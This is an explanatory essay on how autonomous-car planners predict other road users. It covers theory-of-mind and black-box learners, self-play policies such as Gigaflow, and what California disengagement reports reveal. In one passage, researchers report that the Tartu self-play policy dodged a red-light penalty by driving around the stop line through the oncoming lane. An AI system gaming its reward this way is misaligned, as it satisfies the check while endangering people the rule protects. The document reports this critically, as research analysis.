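### Why the black box never merged in front

The black-box and theory-of-mind learners both began with recordings of the driver alone on the road, which taught them basics such as staying in lane and speeding up to the limit. The driver never reacted to another car in these recordings, so the prediction from the black-box learner's neural network hardly changed when the planner evaluated a different plan. In Sadigh's formula, ∂h/∂u was close to zero. The planner let the driver pass because the network predicted that the driver would keep coming whatever the car did.

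More data of the same kind did not help. The driver reacted only mildly when the car drove past at constant speed, and the network could not predict from this how the driver would react to a car pulling in directly ahead. Letting the black-box learner collect its own data did not help either. Its predictions never favored merging in front, so it never attempted the merge and collected no examples of the driver making room. Software trained on encounters like Fowler's at the San Francisco crosswalk could have the same problem.

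The theory-of-mind learner avoided this problem because the researchers had included avoiding other cars among the preferences a driver might have. It gave this preference a weight above zero even after it had only observed a driver alone on the road. It could therefore predict that if a car merged in front of the driver, the driver would brake rather than hit it.

The theory-of-mind learner's success was partly luck. Swamy and colleagues say it would have failed in the same way with a different starting point and data in which the driver never reacted to the car. They also designed the task so that predicting the car's influence on the driver would matter. In an earlier version, the car came up behind a driver and had to get the driver to move over. Most wrong predictions in that version still led to the right plan.

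The black-box learner's problem also has remedies that don't involve theory of mind. Swamy and colleagues suggest better exploration or adding recordings of human drivers interacting. A company with a large collection of recorded traffic should have many examples of people merging in front of each other, and a policy trained by self-play can attempt risky merges safely in simulation. The experiment is good evidence that theory of mind reduces the amount and variety of data a planner needs, but much weaker evidence that a planner with plenty of suitable data needs theory of mind.

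### Drivers who broke the model's assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways without changing the theory-of-mind learner's assumptions. One version had blind spots, another looked only one step ahead, a third swerved away as soon as the car angled slightly towards the driver's lane, and a fourth drove slowly and stopped dead if another car came within two car lengths behind it.

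With little data, the theory-of-mind learner earned more reward than the black-box learner with every altered driver whose results the team plotted. With more data, the black-box learner caught up in most cases but never overtook it. The ranking was roughly the same when the team trained the learners on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. But several of the changes made the driver slower, which made merging in front easier. A planner that always predicted that drivers would make room would do well with these slower drivers, even if it modeled them poorly.

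The hardest test was an aggressive driver who wanted to be just in front of the autonomous car instead of keeping away from it. The theory-of-mind learner wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a lot, so the car merged in front and earned more reward than it would have with an accurate prediction.

The planner planned only a short way ahead. Over that period, merging in front of this driver was a bad choice, so an accurate prediction would have led the car to wait. Over the whole run, however, getting in front early produced a higher reward. The overestimate of how much the driver would brake happened to offset the planner's short planning horizon. The black-box learner's reward did not improve with more data, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to the way its predictions interacted with the planner.

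This result would be alarming on a real road. The car pulled in front of someone who was trying to stay ahead of it, because it wrongly predicted that the person would back off. The maneuver still scored as a success because the reward for progress outweighed the penalties. Swamy and colleagues report rewards but not collision rates, so their results don't show which learner was safer. A planner can earn a higher average reward and still crash more often if the reward for extra progress outweighs the crash penalties.

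The humans were also simulated, and the researchers chose how those humans would depart from the model. Real drivers may misjudge the car's plan, be angry with a passenger, or do something that nobody thought to include. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box learners would usually outperform planners with a theory of mind if they had enough data of the right kind.

### Learning reactions from recorded traffic

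Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *MPCFormer*. They trained a neural network on recordings from US Highway 101 to predict how surrounding vehicles respond to the car's plan. Like Sadigh and colleagues, they treat the car as the leader and the other drivers as followers. But their network learns the followers' reactions directly, without inferring what anyone wants, so it is interaction-aware but has no theory of mind.

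The team tested the planner on a simulated stretch of the same highway, where the car had to change lanes three times within a short distance to reach an exit. They compared it with a rule-based planner and with one trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error. Each planner made 100 attempts at each of six combinations of traffic density and driving style.

| Planner | Reached the exit | Missed the exit | Collided |
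|---|---|---|---|
| MPCFormer | 90–99% | 1–8% | 0–2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 56–82% | 6–12% | 12–32% |
| Rule-based | 29–49% | 35–49% | 13–23% |

This experiment counted collisions, which the Swamy experiment did not, and the planner that anticipated reactions had by far the fewest. It also reached the exit much more often than the rule-based planner, which missed it in more than a third of attempts at every setting. These results are evidence that a planner can handle difficult merges without inferring anyone's goals.

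But unlike the other planners, MPCFormer also had strict limits on how close the car could come to other vehicles, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from anticipating reactions. The baselines were also weak. They crashed in one out of every five or six attempts to leave the motorway, far more often than human drivers do or a cautious rule-based planner should. MPCFormer collided three times in 600 attempts, which is much better than the other two planners but still far too often for a real fleet.

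There is also some reason to doubt that the network learned how drivers react. In a demonstration, Hu and colleagues altered the car's path so that it sped up and moved left, ending about 5 m further forward. The network then predicted that the vehicle in front would travel 4.1 m further than before, and the vehicle behind in the left lane 1.6 m further. Hu and colleagues present the front vehicle's change as a social response. But drivers mostly react to what is ahead of them, so you'd expect the vehicle behind on the left to slow down as the car moved across.

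A more likely explanation is that vehicles in the recordings often speed up together when the traffic ahead clears. The network may have learned that when one car speeds up, its neighbours do too, without learning the cause. A planner relying on such a network could predict that accelerating will make the car in front go faster. The distance limits wouldn't reliably catch this mistake, because they use the positions that the network predicts.

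### When the model of the driver is wrong

A planner that relies on people's reactions can make a new kind of mistake. If it expects a driver to yield and the driver doesn't, the car may already be moving into the driver's lane. When a planner treats the driver as an obstacle and underestimates the driver's willingness to yield, the car waits longer than necessary.

In the merging example, the car loses 5 points by waiting, 1 by merging if the driver brakes, and 20 by merging if the driver holds speed. Merging is better only if the chance that the driver brakes is above 15/19, or about 79%. The basic planner doesn't make this calculation, because it assumes that the driver will certainly choose the best response. It also assumes that the driver knows what the car is about to do. Sadigh's dissertation defends this second assumption for short periods, in which people can guess a car's path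 from its movement so far, but says the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios".

One remedy is to lower the planner's confidence in the model when people act unexpectedly. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, point out that people can always move in ways a model didn't predict, so a plan may look safe when it isn't. The usual solution adds a confidence parameter, β, to the formula for predicting paths:

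P(path) ∝ exp(β × R(path))

When β is high, the software predicts that the person will almost certainly take the path with the highest reward, and when β is zero, it treats every path as equally likely. The software uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of β from the person's observed actions.

Suppose the planner uses only two values of β. If β is 1, the model is right and the driver has a 95% chance of braking at each moment. If β is 0, the model doesn't help predict what the driver will do and the chance is 50%. The planner starts with a 90% probability that the model is right, so it puts the chance of braking at 91%, and the car starts to edge over. If the driver doesn't brake, the probability that the model is right falls to 47% and the predicted chance of braking falls to 71%. This is below the 79% that the merge requires, so the car should move back. If the driver still hasn't braked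 a moment later, the predicted chance falls to 54%.

The planner doesn't need to know whether the driver who isn't braking is aggressive or hasn't seen the car. In either case the model's predictions have failed, so the planner stops relying on them. Researchers demonstrated the technique with a small quadcopter flying around a person. When the person moved in ways the model didn't explain, the quadcopter's forecasts became less certain, and it planned its path to allow for the uncertainty.

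As the software's confidence in its model of a person falls, its forecast spreads to cover more of the road, and the car again behaves like a cautious planner that can freeze in heavy traffic. The technique also works only if the person does something surprising early enough. If a driver behaves normally until the last half second, the software has no evidence before then that its model is wrong.

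People may also change how they drive after a few encounters with these cars. A driver who brakes to let the first car merge may be less willing to brake for the tenth, especially after learning that autonomous cars back off when nobody makes room. A planner using weights learned before the cars arrived would then overestimate how often people yield. Updating β would help during each encounter, but until someone retrained the model, the planner would keep starting merges that it had to abandon.

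A planner can limit the damage from all these mistakes by combining theory of mind with a separate safety check of the kind described earlier. RSS, for example, allows some merges that rely on the driver behind to respond, and the planner could use its theory-of-mind model to choose among the merges that pass the check. If the model wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would make room, the check would still reject a merge that left that driver too little distance to stop. But the check assumes that the driver behind will respond, and a driver looking at a phone may not.

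## Can a car learn to drive among people without an explicit model of them?

A planner with a theory of mind depends on what its designers assume about drivers. Self-play replaces most of those assumptions with practice in simulation. Engineers fill a simulated map with cars, let one neural network drive all of them, and reward it when a car reaches its destination without crashing. This network, called the policy, uses what a car can observe to choose an action, such as braking or steering left. Training makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected. Engineers don't give the policy a model of how other drivers behave, so it has to learn this by driving among copies of itself.

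Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess. In those games, a strategy that holds up against the strongest opponent also holds up against weaker ones. In driving, however, whether an action is safe depends on what other road users expect. Keeping left is as safe as keeping right if everyone does it, but a car that keeps left is dangerous where everyone else keeps right. A policy trained by self-play can therefore drive perfectly among copies of itself but badly among people, because they may follow different conventions.

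### 1.6 billion kilometres without a human driver

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The run cost less than $8,000, based on the team's estimate of under $5 per million km.

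Each simulated world used one of eight maps and held up to 150 road users heading for random destinations. A car could observe its neighbours' positions, speeds and sizes, but not their destinations.

The reward had nine terms. The policy gained points for reaching waypoints and moving forward. It lost points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing the line at a red light, and taking time. The ninth term covered staying in lane and driving in the right direction.

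The team also varied the copies. They ranged in size from a pedestrian to a large vehicle, and each drew its own weights for most of the reward terms. For example, every agent gained 1 point for reaching a waypoint, but for a crash at 10 m/s the most reckless lost 1 point and the most careful lost 4. Some agents tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Up to 5% were sometimes blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard at random moments. Each agent had access to its own weights but not to the others', so the policy could not rely on the car in front driving sensibly.

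*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes Gigaflow's reward terms as "individually tuned", while Gigaflow's makers call the reward minimalistic. The policy was trained without human driving data, but people chose the nine reward terms and the range of weights for each. They also wrote some conventions into the reward, such as driving in the marked direction and stopping at red lights, so the policy didn't have to discover them.

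The same policy then beat the best earlier results on three standard tests without training on any of them. On three sets of routes in CARLA, a simulator with scripted hazards such as a pedestrian darting out, it scored between 92 and 99 out of 100. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner. On Waymax, which starts from scenes that Waymo recorded, it scored 99.2 on a scale the team devised, against 94.3 for the best earlier result.

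Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe this as driving amidst human drivers, which is an overstatement. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other vehicles started where real ones had been, but the intelligent driver model, a simple car-following formula, then controlled their speed. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) reports that a planner that can't change lanes and assumes everyone else keeps a constant velocity scores 92.1 on the same nuPlan scenes. Gigaflow's 93.8 is a real improvement, but the test hardly requires understanding other drivers.

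In another test, copies of the policy, set to drive cautiously, controlled every car and averaged more than 3 million km between collisions or departures from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the copies never interacted with a person, so the comparison is weak evidence of safety on a real street.

### Which conventions emerged

The cars learned some cooperation, although they were not explicitly rewarded for taking turns. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway. Early in training, the cars crashed or got stuck in the blocked lanes. After about 90 million km of practice, they merged reliably and every car got through.

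*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* looks more closely at which rules such policies follow. It comes from a team at the University of Tartu in Estonia that hopes to put a self-play policy on the city's streets. The team followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, using networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and built scenes to test particular rules.

| Situation | What the policy did |
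|---|---|
| Car has to turn but starts in the wrong lane | Changed lanes first in 127 of 128 scenes |
| Two cars meet, and the one on the side road should give way | No collisions in 63 scenes, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waits at a crosswalk | Stopped in 39% of 64 scenes |
| Pedestrian walks across | Stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front in 15% |

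At junctions, the two cars always settled who went first, but they seem to have used some cue other than the law. When the team hid the lines that mark who should give way, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 scenes.

These results make sense given the reward. The policy had a reason to change lanes, because a car that turns from the wrong lane may hit someone or miss its waypoint. But making a pedestrian wait doesn't reduce the reward as long as the car doesn't hit them. Human drivers often fail to yield too, as at the zebra crossing in Munich, but they presumably know that the pedestrian has priority.

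Putting a rule into the reward didn't guarantee that the policy would follow it either. The Tartu simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but drew the line only across the lane that enters the junction. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane and running the light. The team watched 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found this behaviour in about 16% of them. Most of the others occurred because CARLA counts a violation if the light changes when a car has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction, and the Tartu simulator did not.

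Overtaking showed that the policy relied on others to cooperate. It would pull out when another car was coming, both cars would brake, and neither would back off.

The two Tartu policies had overall scores between 17 and 30 on CARLA's routes, far below Gigaflow's. But the one that crashed less hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost points mainly by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. Self-play had taught it to avoid collisions much better than to obey traffic laws.

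### More practice did not help with strangers

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether enough self-play would prepare a policy for unfamiliar traffic. They trained policies for 100 billion steps and evaluated them along the way. A policy trained with a simple reward almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself, but it caused collisions about ten times as often among cars that followed the intelligent driver model. The higher rate did not steadily improve with training, and a more detailed reward widened the gap.

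The unfamiliar cars kept to their lanes and responded predictably to the car ahead, which should make them easier to share a road with than human drivers. The policy seems to have failed because it was trained with different drivers.

The team then combined the policy with the lane-keeping planner that had done so well on nuPlan. The planner drives when it finds a workable path, and the policy takes over when it doesn't. Before the car takes one of the policy's preferred actions, the software simulates the next second, assuming everyone else keeps a constant velocity. On 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction, this raised the score from 45 to 57 among cars following the intelligent driver model, and from 37 to 52 among recorded traffic. Some of this gain probably came from smoother driving, which the score also rewards. Still, a very crude explicit forecast seems to have helped a policy that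 had learned about other drivers from experience.

Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow with narrowing the gap by varying its agents. That seems plausible, since a policy trained among blind drivers and drivers that brake at random can't rely on others responding in any particular way. The researchers' own tests had no traffic lights or stop signs, so they measured how cars negotiate with each other, not whether they obey signals.

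Gigaflow's agents vary, but *SHRED* (2026) points out that they all move according to the same vehicle dynamics. Its pedestrians therefore moved like very small cars, unable to sidestep or turn on the spot. A policy could learn from them that small things cross the road, but not how a person hesitates at a kerb. *SHRED* trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, with different dynamics, rewards and goals for each.

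### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried adding a small amount of human driving data instead of more reward terms. Their reward is just 1 point for reaching the destination and minus 1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

With this reward alone, self-play produced a policy that rushed. In scenes taken from nine-second recordings, the pure self-play policy finished in 3.8 seconds on average, while the policies with some human data took 6.4 seconds. It rushed because of discounting, a standard part of reinforcement learning that makes later rewards count for less. Each tenth of a second reduces the value of a reward by 1%, so arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 points and arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.53. If a crash ends the drive and loses a point, a policy could accept a crash risk of roughly 10% to save those 2.6 seconds and still expect about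 the same reward. The reward therefore gave the policy little incentive to slow down, though its actual collision rate was much lower than 10%.

To correct this, the team first trained a separate network, the anchor, to copy human driving. The shortest useful recording was 30 minutes long, made up of 200 scenes in which a person drove a Waymo vehicle. They then trained the policy by self-play as before, with a penalty for differing from the anchor. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

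D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability that the anchor takes action a, q(a) is the probability that the policy takes it, and the sum covers all actions. Training minimizes the usual self-play loss plus 0.075 × D, averaged over the situations that the policy's own actions lead to.

Suppose that the anchor, approaching a junction, waits 90% of the time and goes 10% of the time.

| Policy's chance of waiting | D |
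|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1.76 |
| 1% | 3.82 |

The penalty rises steeply as the policy rules out what people usually do, but the policy can still depart from the anchor where doing so earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. This matters because the anchor, trained on 30 minutes of data, reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes.

The team tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. For comparison, they also tested SMART, a model trained on the whole dataset to imitate recorded traffic.

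| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

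Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a model that had learned from 2,500 times as much. The remaining collisions were also less severe. In pure self-play, 23% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% with an anchor. That is about 50 serious crashes in 10,000 scenes against about one. (The paper's average severity for pure self-play, 2.1 m/s, is too low to be consistent with its own breakdown, which implies at least 2.4 m/s, so these figures may contain an error.)

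However, the cars left the road about twice as often. With 30 minutes of data, this offset the fall in collisions, and the share of scenes that went entirely well barely changed. The simulator may cause part of the increase. When the team replayed the human drivers' paths using the simulator's limited set of actions, even those paths left the mapped road in 1.2% of scenes. A policy that drives more like a person may be subject to the same errors.

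It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from understanding other drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues observed in videos that the anchored policies keep larger gaps, cut in less and yield at intersections. But these policies also drive much more slowly, which prevents collisions whether or not they understand other drivers. Comparing them with a pure self-play policy limited to human speeds would help separate the two explanations.

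Researchers disagree about whether to use human data like this. *SPACeR* (2025), which anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, warns that policies that only maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation stops a policy from exploring beyond the driving in the recordings. That would be a serious drawback in a game, where an unfamiliar strategy can be a better one. But unfamiliar strategies are hazardous among human drivers, so the case for some kind of anchor seems stronger on the road.

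### Recorded people cannot react

All the collision rates in the table come from encounters with road users who could not respond. If the policy's car slowed down, the recorded car behind did not react and could hit it. Collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from about 0.6% of scenes with pure self-play to between 1.0% and 1.3% with 30 minutes to 3 hours of data. This may simply be because a slower car is easier to run into.

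Testing with recorded traffic also favors policies that treat people as objects on fixed paths, which is the assumption that makes a planner freeze in a crowd. The team trained some policies directly against recorded traffic, where they could learn that nobody ever makes room. These policies caused at-fault collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, a lower rate than any policy in the table, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes when they drove among copies of themselves.

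The advantage of human data is also smaller in harder scenes. In the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed, the anchored policies that had practised on the most maps and had at least 30 minutes of human data caused at-fault collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% for pure self-play. But the imitation model's rate was 2.7%, so the anchored policies' lead over it almost disappeared, although the paper's main text describes the margins as unchanged. Human data helped less when the other cars followed the intelligent driver model and could react. In that test, the rate was 3.8% for pure self-play and 2.2% to 3.6% for anchored policies.

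A thirty-minute sample of human driving therefore makes a self-play policy fit in better with recorded traffic, but none of these experiments tested the policy with people who could respond by changing what they did.

### From camera images to a path

The policies discussed so far received a list of where everything was. A car on the road has to rely on its sensors, as end-to-end networks do. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies self-play to such networks by giving the simulated cars rendered views of the road.

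*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a system that learns to drive in two stages, neither of which copies human driving. First, a "teacher" learns by reinforcement learning, with exact information about everything around it. Then a "student" that receives only camera images learns to reproduce the teacher's paths. The student proposes 64 paths, predicts six scores for each, and chooses the path with the best total.

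The student as described has no component that forecasts where other people will go. But one of the six scores it predicts is whether a path would avoid a collision, and another concerns how soon a collision might happen. To predict these correctly, the student needs some information about where others will be. It therefore makes a kind of forecast, but of whether a path would hit something rather than of what a person is about to do.

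On NAVSIM, a test built from recorded scenes, the student scored 94.8, the same as the human who originally drove them. A version trained with extra simulated scenes scored 95.3. Matching the human's total doesn't make the student as safe, because the human had a perfect score for avoiding collisions and lost points mostly for slow progress. The student scored 99.0 for avoiding collisions but beat the human on progress, 93.1 to 87.5.

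The score also doesn't show that the student understands other road users. The student works from camera images of a single moment, so it can't compare frames to measure how fast anyone is moving, though it may be able to guess from cues such as a car's position in its lane. Its strong performance with so little information about movement suggests that most of the test's scenes don't require much prediction.

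The teacher's training also limits what the student can learn about people. In the published experiments, pedestrians repeated their recorded movements, while other vehicles either did the same or followed the intelligent driver model. This training includes no examples of pedestrians responding to a car. Xiaomi's team acknowledges that such traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do, and uses self-play for the version it deploys. But as *DriveZero* describes it, self-play covers only the background vehicles, so the pedestrians still don't react.

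Other developers also use self-play to train vehicles meant for public roads. Plus' *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the company trains its autonomous trucks this way because driving is "a rolling negotiation". The trucks may also have a separate prediction module, since a developer can use both, as Waymo does.

### A model nobody wrote

Self-play policies respond sensibly to other road users. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed road users from a scene one at a time and measured how much the policy's choice of action changed. It changed most when they removed road users who mattered, and the policy could ignore a parked car a few metres away. In other tests, with scripted cars, the policy turned left across an oncoming car if that car yielded, and waited if it didn't. When a car behind accelerated towards it, the policy moved briefly into the oncoming lane to get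 out of the way.

A driver could do all of this by watching how others move, without working out what they want. Gigaflow's policy could hardly have done more. It has no memory and does not observe other cars' acceleration, so each decision rests on a snapshot of positions and speeds. A car 20 m from a junction and travelling at 5 m/s may be braking to give way or speeding up to go first, and the snapshot is the same in both cases. The policy can respond a fraction of a second later, when the speed has changed, but it can't compare the new speed with the earlier one to infer an intention. Other self-play policies, including the one that Cornelisse and colleagues trained, have some memory, so this limit is specific to Gigaflow's design.

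The best direct evidence about what end-to-end networks contain is still the probing work by Jeon and colleagues, who found forecasts of nearby vehicles' positions. A forecast of position is less than a model of intention, because a car may be slowing for a pedestrian, a parking space or a turn, and what it does a few seconds later depends on which.

Self-play would be a good setting to test whether a driving policy has learned an implicit model of other drivers, because researchers can see each agent's destination but the other agents can't. Researchers could train a probe to read a neighbour's destination from the policy's internal activity, then change that activity and see whether the car behaves as if the neighbour were going somewhere else. If both the probe and the intervention worked, especially where position and speed alone weren't enough to predict the destination, the policy would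 have something close to an implicit theory of mind.

Present evidence suggests that these systems learn, without anyone programming it, a model of how other road users move and respond, but not of what they want. That model reflects the road users present in training. A pure self-play policy trains with copies of itself, which explains why it can be nearly faultless among them but unreliable among road users it did not train with.

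This may also be why a small amount of human data helps so much. The anchor learns only how a person drives, and it isn't directly taught how other people will respond. But in self-play the same network drives every car, so making the policy drive more like a person also makes the other cars it practises with drive more like people. Cornelisse and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the anchor works.

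An implicit model of other drivers is harder to check than an explicit one. In a planner like the one Sadigh and colleagues built, an engineer can look up the weights that determine how readily drivers brake in the software's predictions. The Tartu team had to infer its policy's implicit predictions about other drivers by watching recordings of the policy getting stuck.

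## What do disengagement reports show about misread intentions?

Outsiders rarely see recordings of the cars that companies test on public roads. For more than ten years, the main public record of what went wrong in those tests was the annual disengagement reports that California required from the companies. The share of disengagements that companies blamed on bad predictions runs from almost none at one company to 60% at another. Much of that difference seems to come from how companies worded their entries, so the reports may not reliably show how often a car misjudged what someone was about to do.

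### One line for each takeover

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* took effect in September 2014 and applied to every company with a permit to test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads. It counts a switch out of autonomous mode as a disengagement if the technology has failed, or if safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. In a test car without a driver, a switch counts if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires it.

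For each disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, whether a driver was present, who or what ended autonomous mode, and the cause, in language a non-technical person could follow. It also had to report each car's monthly autonomous miles.

Most entries are very short. Waymo (2016) listed one from May 2016 with the location "Highway", the type "Safe Operation" and the cause "Disengage for incorrect behavior prediction of other traffic participants". A reader can't tell who the other participants were, what the car expected them to do, or what they did instead. Entries from 2017 in Consumer Watchdog's *Look What's Making Self-Driving Cars Freak Out* include "Vehicle cut in" and "Cyclist riding from sidewalk into crosswalk". These describe what the other road user did, but not whether the software predicted it.

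The last annual figures came out in February 2026. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) (the DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles). The total for the year before was about 4.5 million, as California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports. The advocacy group behind Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* took these counts for three companies from the state's data:

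| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The DMV warns against using the reports to compare companies, and the causes of disengagements can't be determined from the counts alone. The counts therefore don't establish that Zoox's software is three times as good as Waymo's or nearly a hundred times as good as Nuro's.

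### Whose predictions were wrong?

Several teams have sorted the stated causes into categories. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) analyses what triggered disengagements between 2014 and 2017 and identifies several shortcomings in the state's rules. *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) uses only 5,731 of nearly 160,000 disengagements from 2014 to 2018. It excludes about 147,000 because two companies had described every human takeover in the same words.

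The largest recent study comes from the US Department of Transportation. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) read every distinct description in the 2022 and 2023 disengagement reports and assigned each a cause. The table compares these studies with Waymo's categories. The 2017 figures are from The Robot Report.

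| Reports | Disengagements | Prediction | Other road users' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2016 | 124 | 5% | 8% |
| Waymo, 2017 | 63 | 8% | 2% |
| All companies, 2014–18 (Boggs and colleagues) | 5,731 | No such category | 12%, including weather and roadworks |
| All companies, 2022 (Khan and colleagues) | 8,151 | 19% | 2%, including roadworks |
| All companies, 2023 (Khan and colleagues) | 6,466 | 31% | 1%, including roadworks |

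Prediction was the largest category in the disengagement reports across 2022 and 2023, at 24%. On its face, this is good evidence that misjudging other road users was the main weakness of test cars.

However, Apple filed 62% of the reports in 2022 and 2023. Khan and colleagues classified 25% of its 5,982 reports in 2022 and 60% of its 3,194 reports in 2023 as prediction errors. Those roughly 3,400 reports make up 97% of all the prediction errors in the study. Only about 2% of the other companies' reports were prediction errors. The share was roughly half for Zoox, but it filed just 25 reports in the two years.

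Apple's jump from 25% to 60% in prediction reports is suspicious too, because the share of its reports under planning fell from 32% to 8% in the same year. It seems more likely that similar events were labeled differently than that its cars became better at planning and worse at prediction. For example, if a car fails to yield because it wrongly expects a pedestrian to wait, the cause could fairly be reported as either prediction or failure to yield, which the study counts as planning. Across all companies, failures to yield dropped from 12% of reports to 1% between the two years.

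Companies also gave their safety drivers prompts for describing what had happened, and Khan and colleagues noticed that these prompts changed between 2022 and 2023. The nearly 15,000 reports contain only 542 distinct descriptions, so changing one stock phrase could move hundreds of events from one category to another.

*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) attributes 1,926 of 6,584 disengagements to incorrect predictions that led to a poor plan. Ward used software to group the disengagement descriptions by the words they contained, then sorted the largest group by cause. This total comes from the same data as the high figure for 2023, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. Apple alone accounts for roughly 1,900 prediction errors that year, so Ward's total is probably little more than a count of that company's stock phrase.

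Researchers also disagree on how to classify such entries. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* counts Waymo's 2019 "incorrect behavior prediction" entries as perception problems, along with failures to detect objects.

Even a correctly labelled entry is limited evidence of whether cars need models of intention. It shows that the forecast was wrong, but it can't show that a model of the person's goals would have done better than, say, a more accurate estimate of their speed.

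### Takeovers that companies leave out

Companies also decide which takeovers to report. In its 2016 report, Waymo listed only 124 disengagements, though it said its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. To judge whether a driver's takeover had mattered for safety, engineers replayed it in a simulator that predicted what the car and the people around it would otherwise have done. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo disregards takeovers if nothing bad happens in the simulation.

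Such a simulator needs its own model of other people, and a mistake in that model could hide the car's mistakes. Suppose a car pulls out in front of a van because it predicts that the van will slow down, and the test driver brakes. If the simulated van slows down as predicted, the replay ends harmlessly and the takeover may never appear in the report. However, Waymo ran thousands of variations on each event with different speeds and timings, which should catch some of these cases.

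The simulations also suggest that the car often wouldn't have crashed even if the driver hadn't taken over. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, describe Google's first report, from before its car project became Waymo. Google reported 69 driver takeovers, and its simulator predicted that 13 of them would have ended in a collision if the driver hadn't taken over. The other 56 still mattered for safety, in some cases because the car had to yield properly to pedestrians or cyclists.

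If a car waits at a junction so long that drivers behind it lose patience, the test driver may take over to get traffic moving. Safety didn't require that takeover, so it may not appear in the disengagement reports. Waymo's report lists "smoothing traffic flow" among the non-safety reasons its drivers took control. The reports were designed to catch dangerous mistakes, so they are a poor guide to whether cars make progress or behave as other people expect.

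Some companies did report excessive caution, though. Ward counted common words in the 312 distinct descriptions from 2023 and found "accelerator" 65 times and "brake" 36 times, in phrases about the driver pressing a pedal. Drivers apparently often took over to speed the car up. The counts come from distinct descriptions rather than individual events, so they don't measure how common this was.

The records also have simpler problems. Sinha, Chand and colleagues spent more than three months turning the reports for 2014 to 2019 into usable data for *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (2021), partly because some companies submitted handwritten ones. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found that some disengagements described in crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports. Test routes vary too. The share of disengagements that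 happened on ordinary streets fell from about 60% in 2022 to 24% in 2023, and a car on a freeway meets very few pedestrians.

The largest gap in disengagement reports is commercial service, because companies with a permit to run one don't have to report disengagements on those trips. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's driving in the state at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of it with passengers on board. Waymo's last annual disengagement report covers only 3.3 million test miles and leaves out the cars that deal with the public most.

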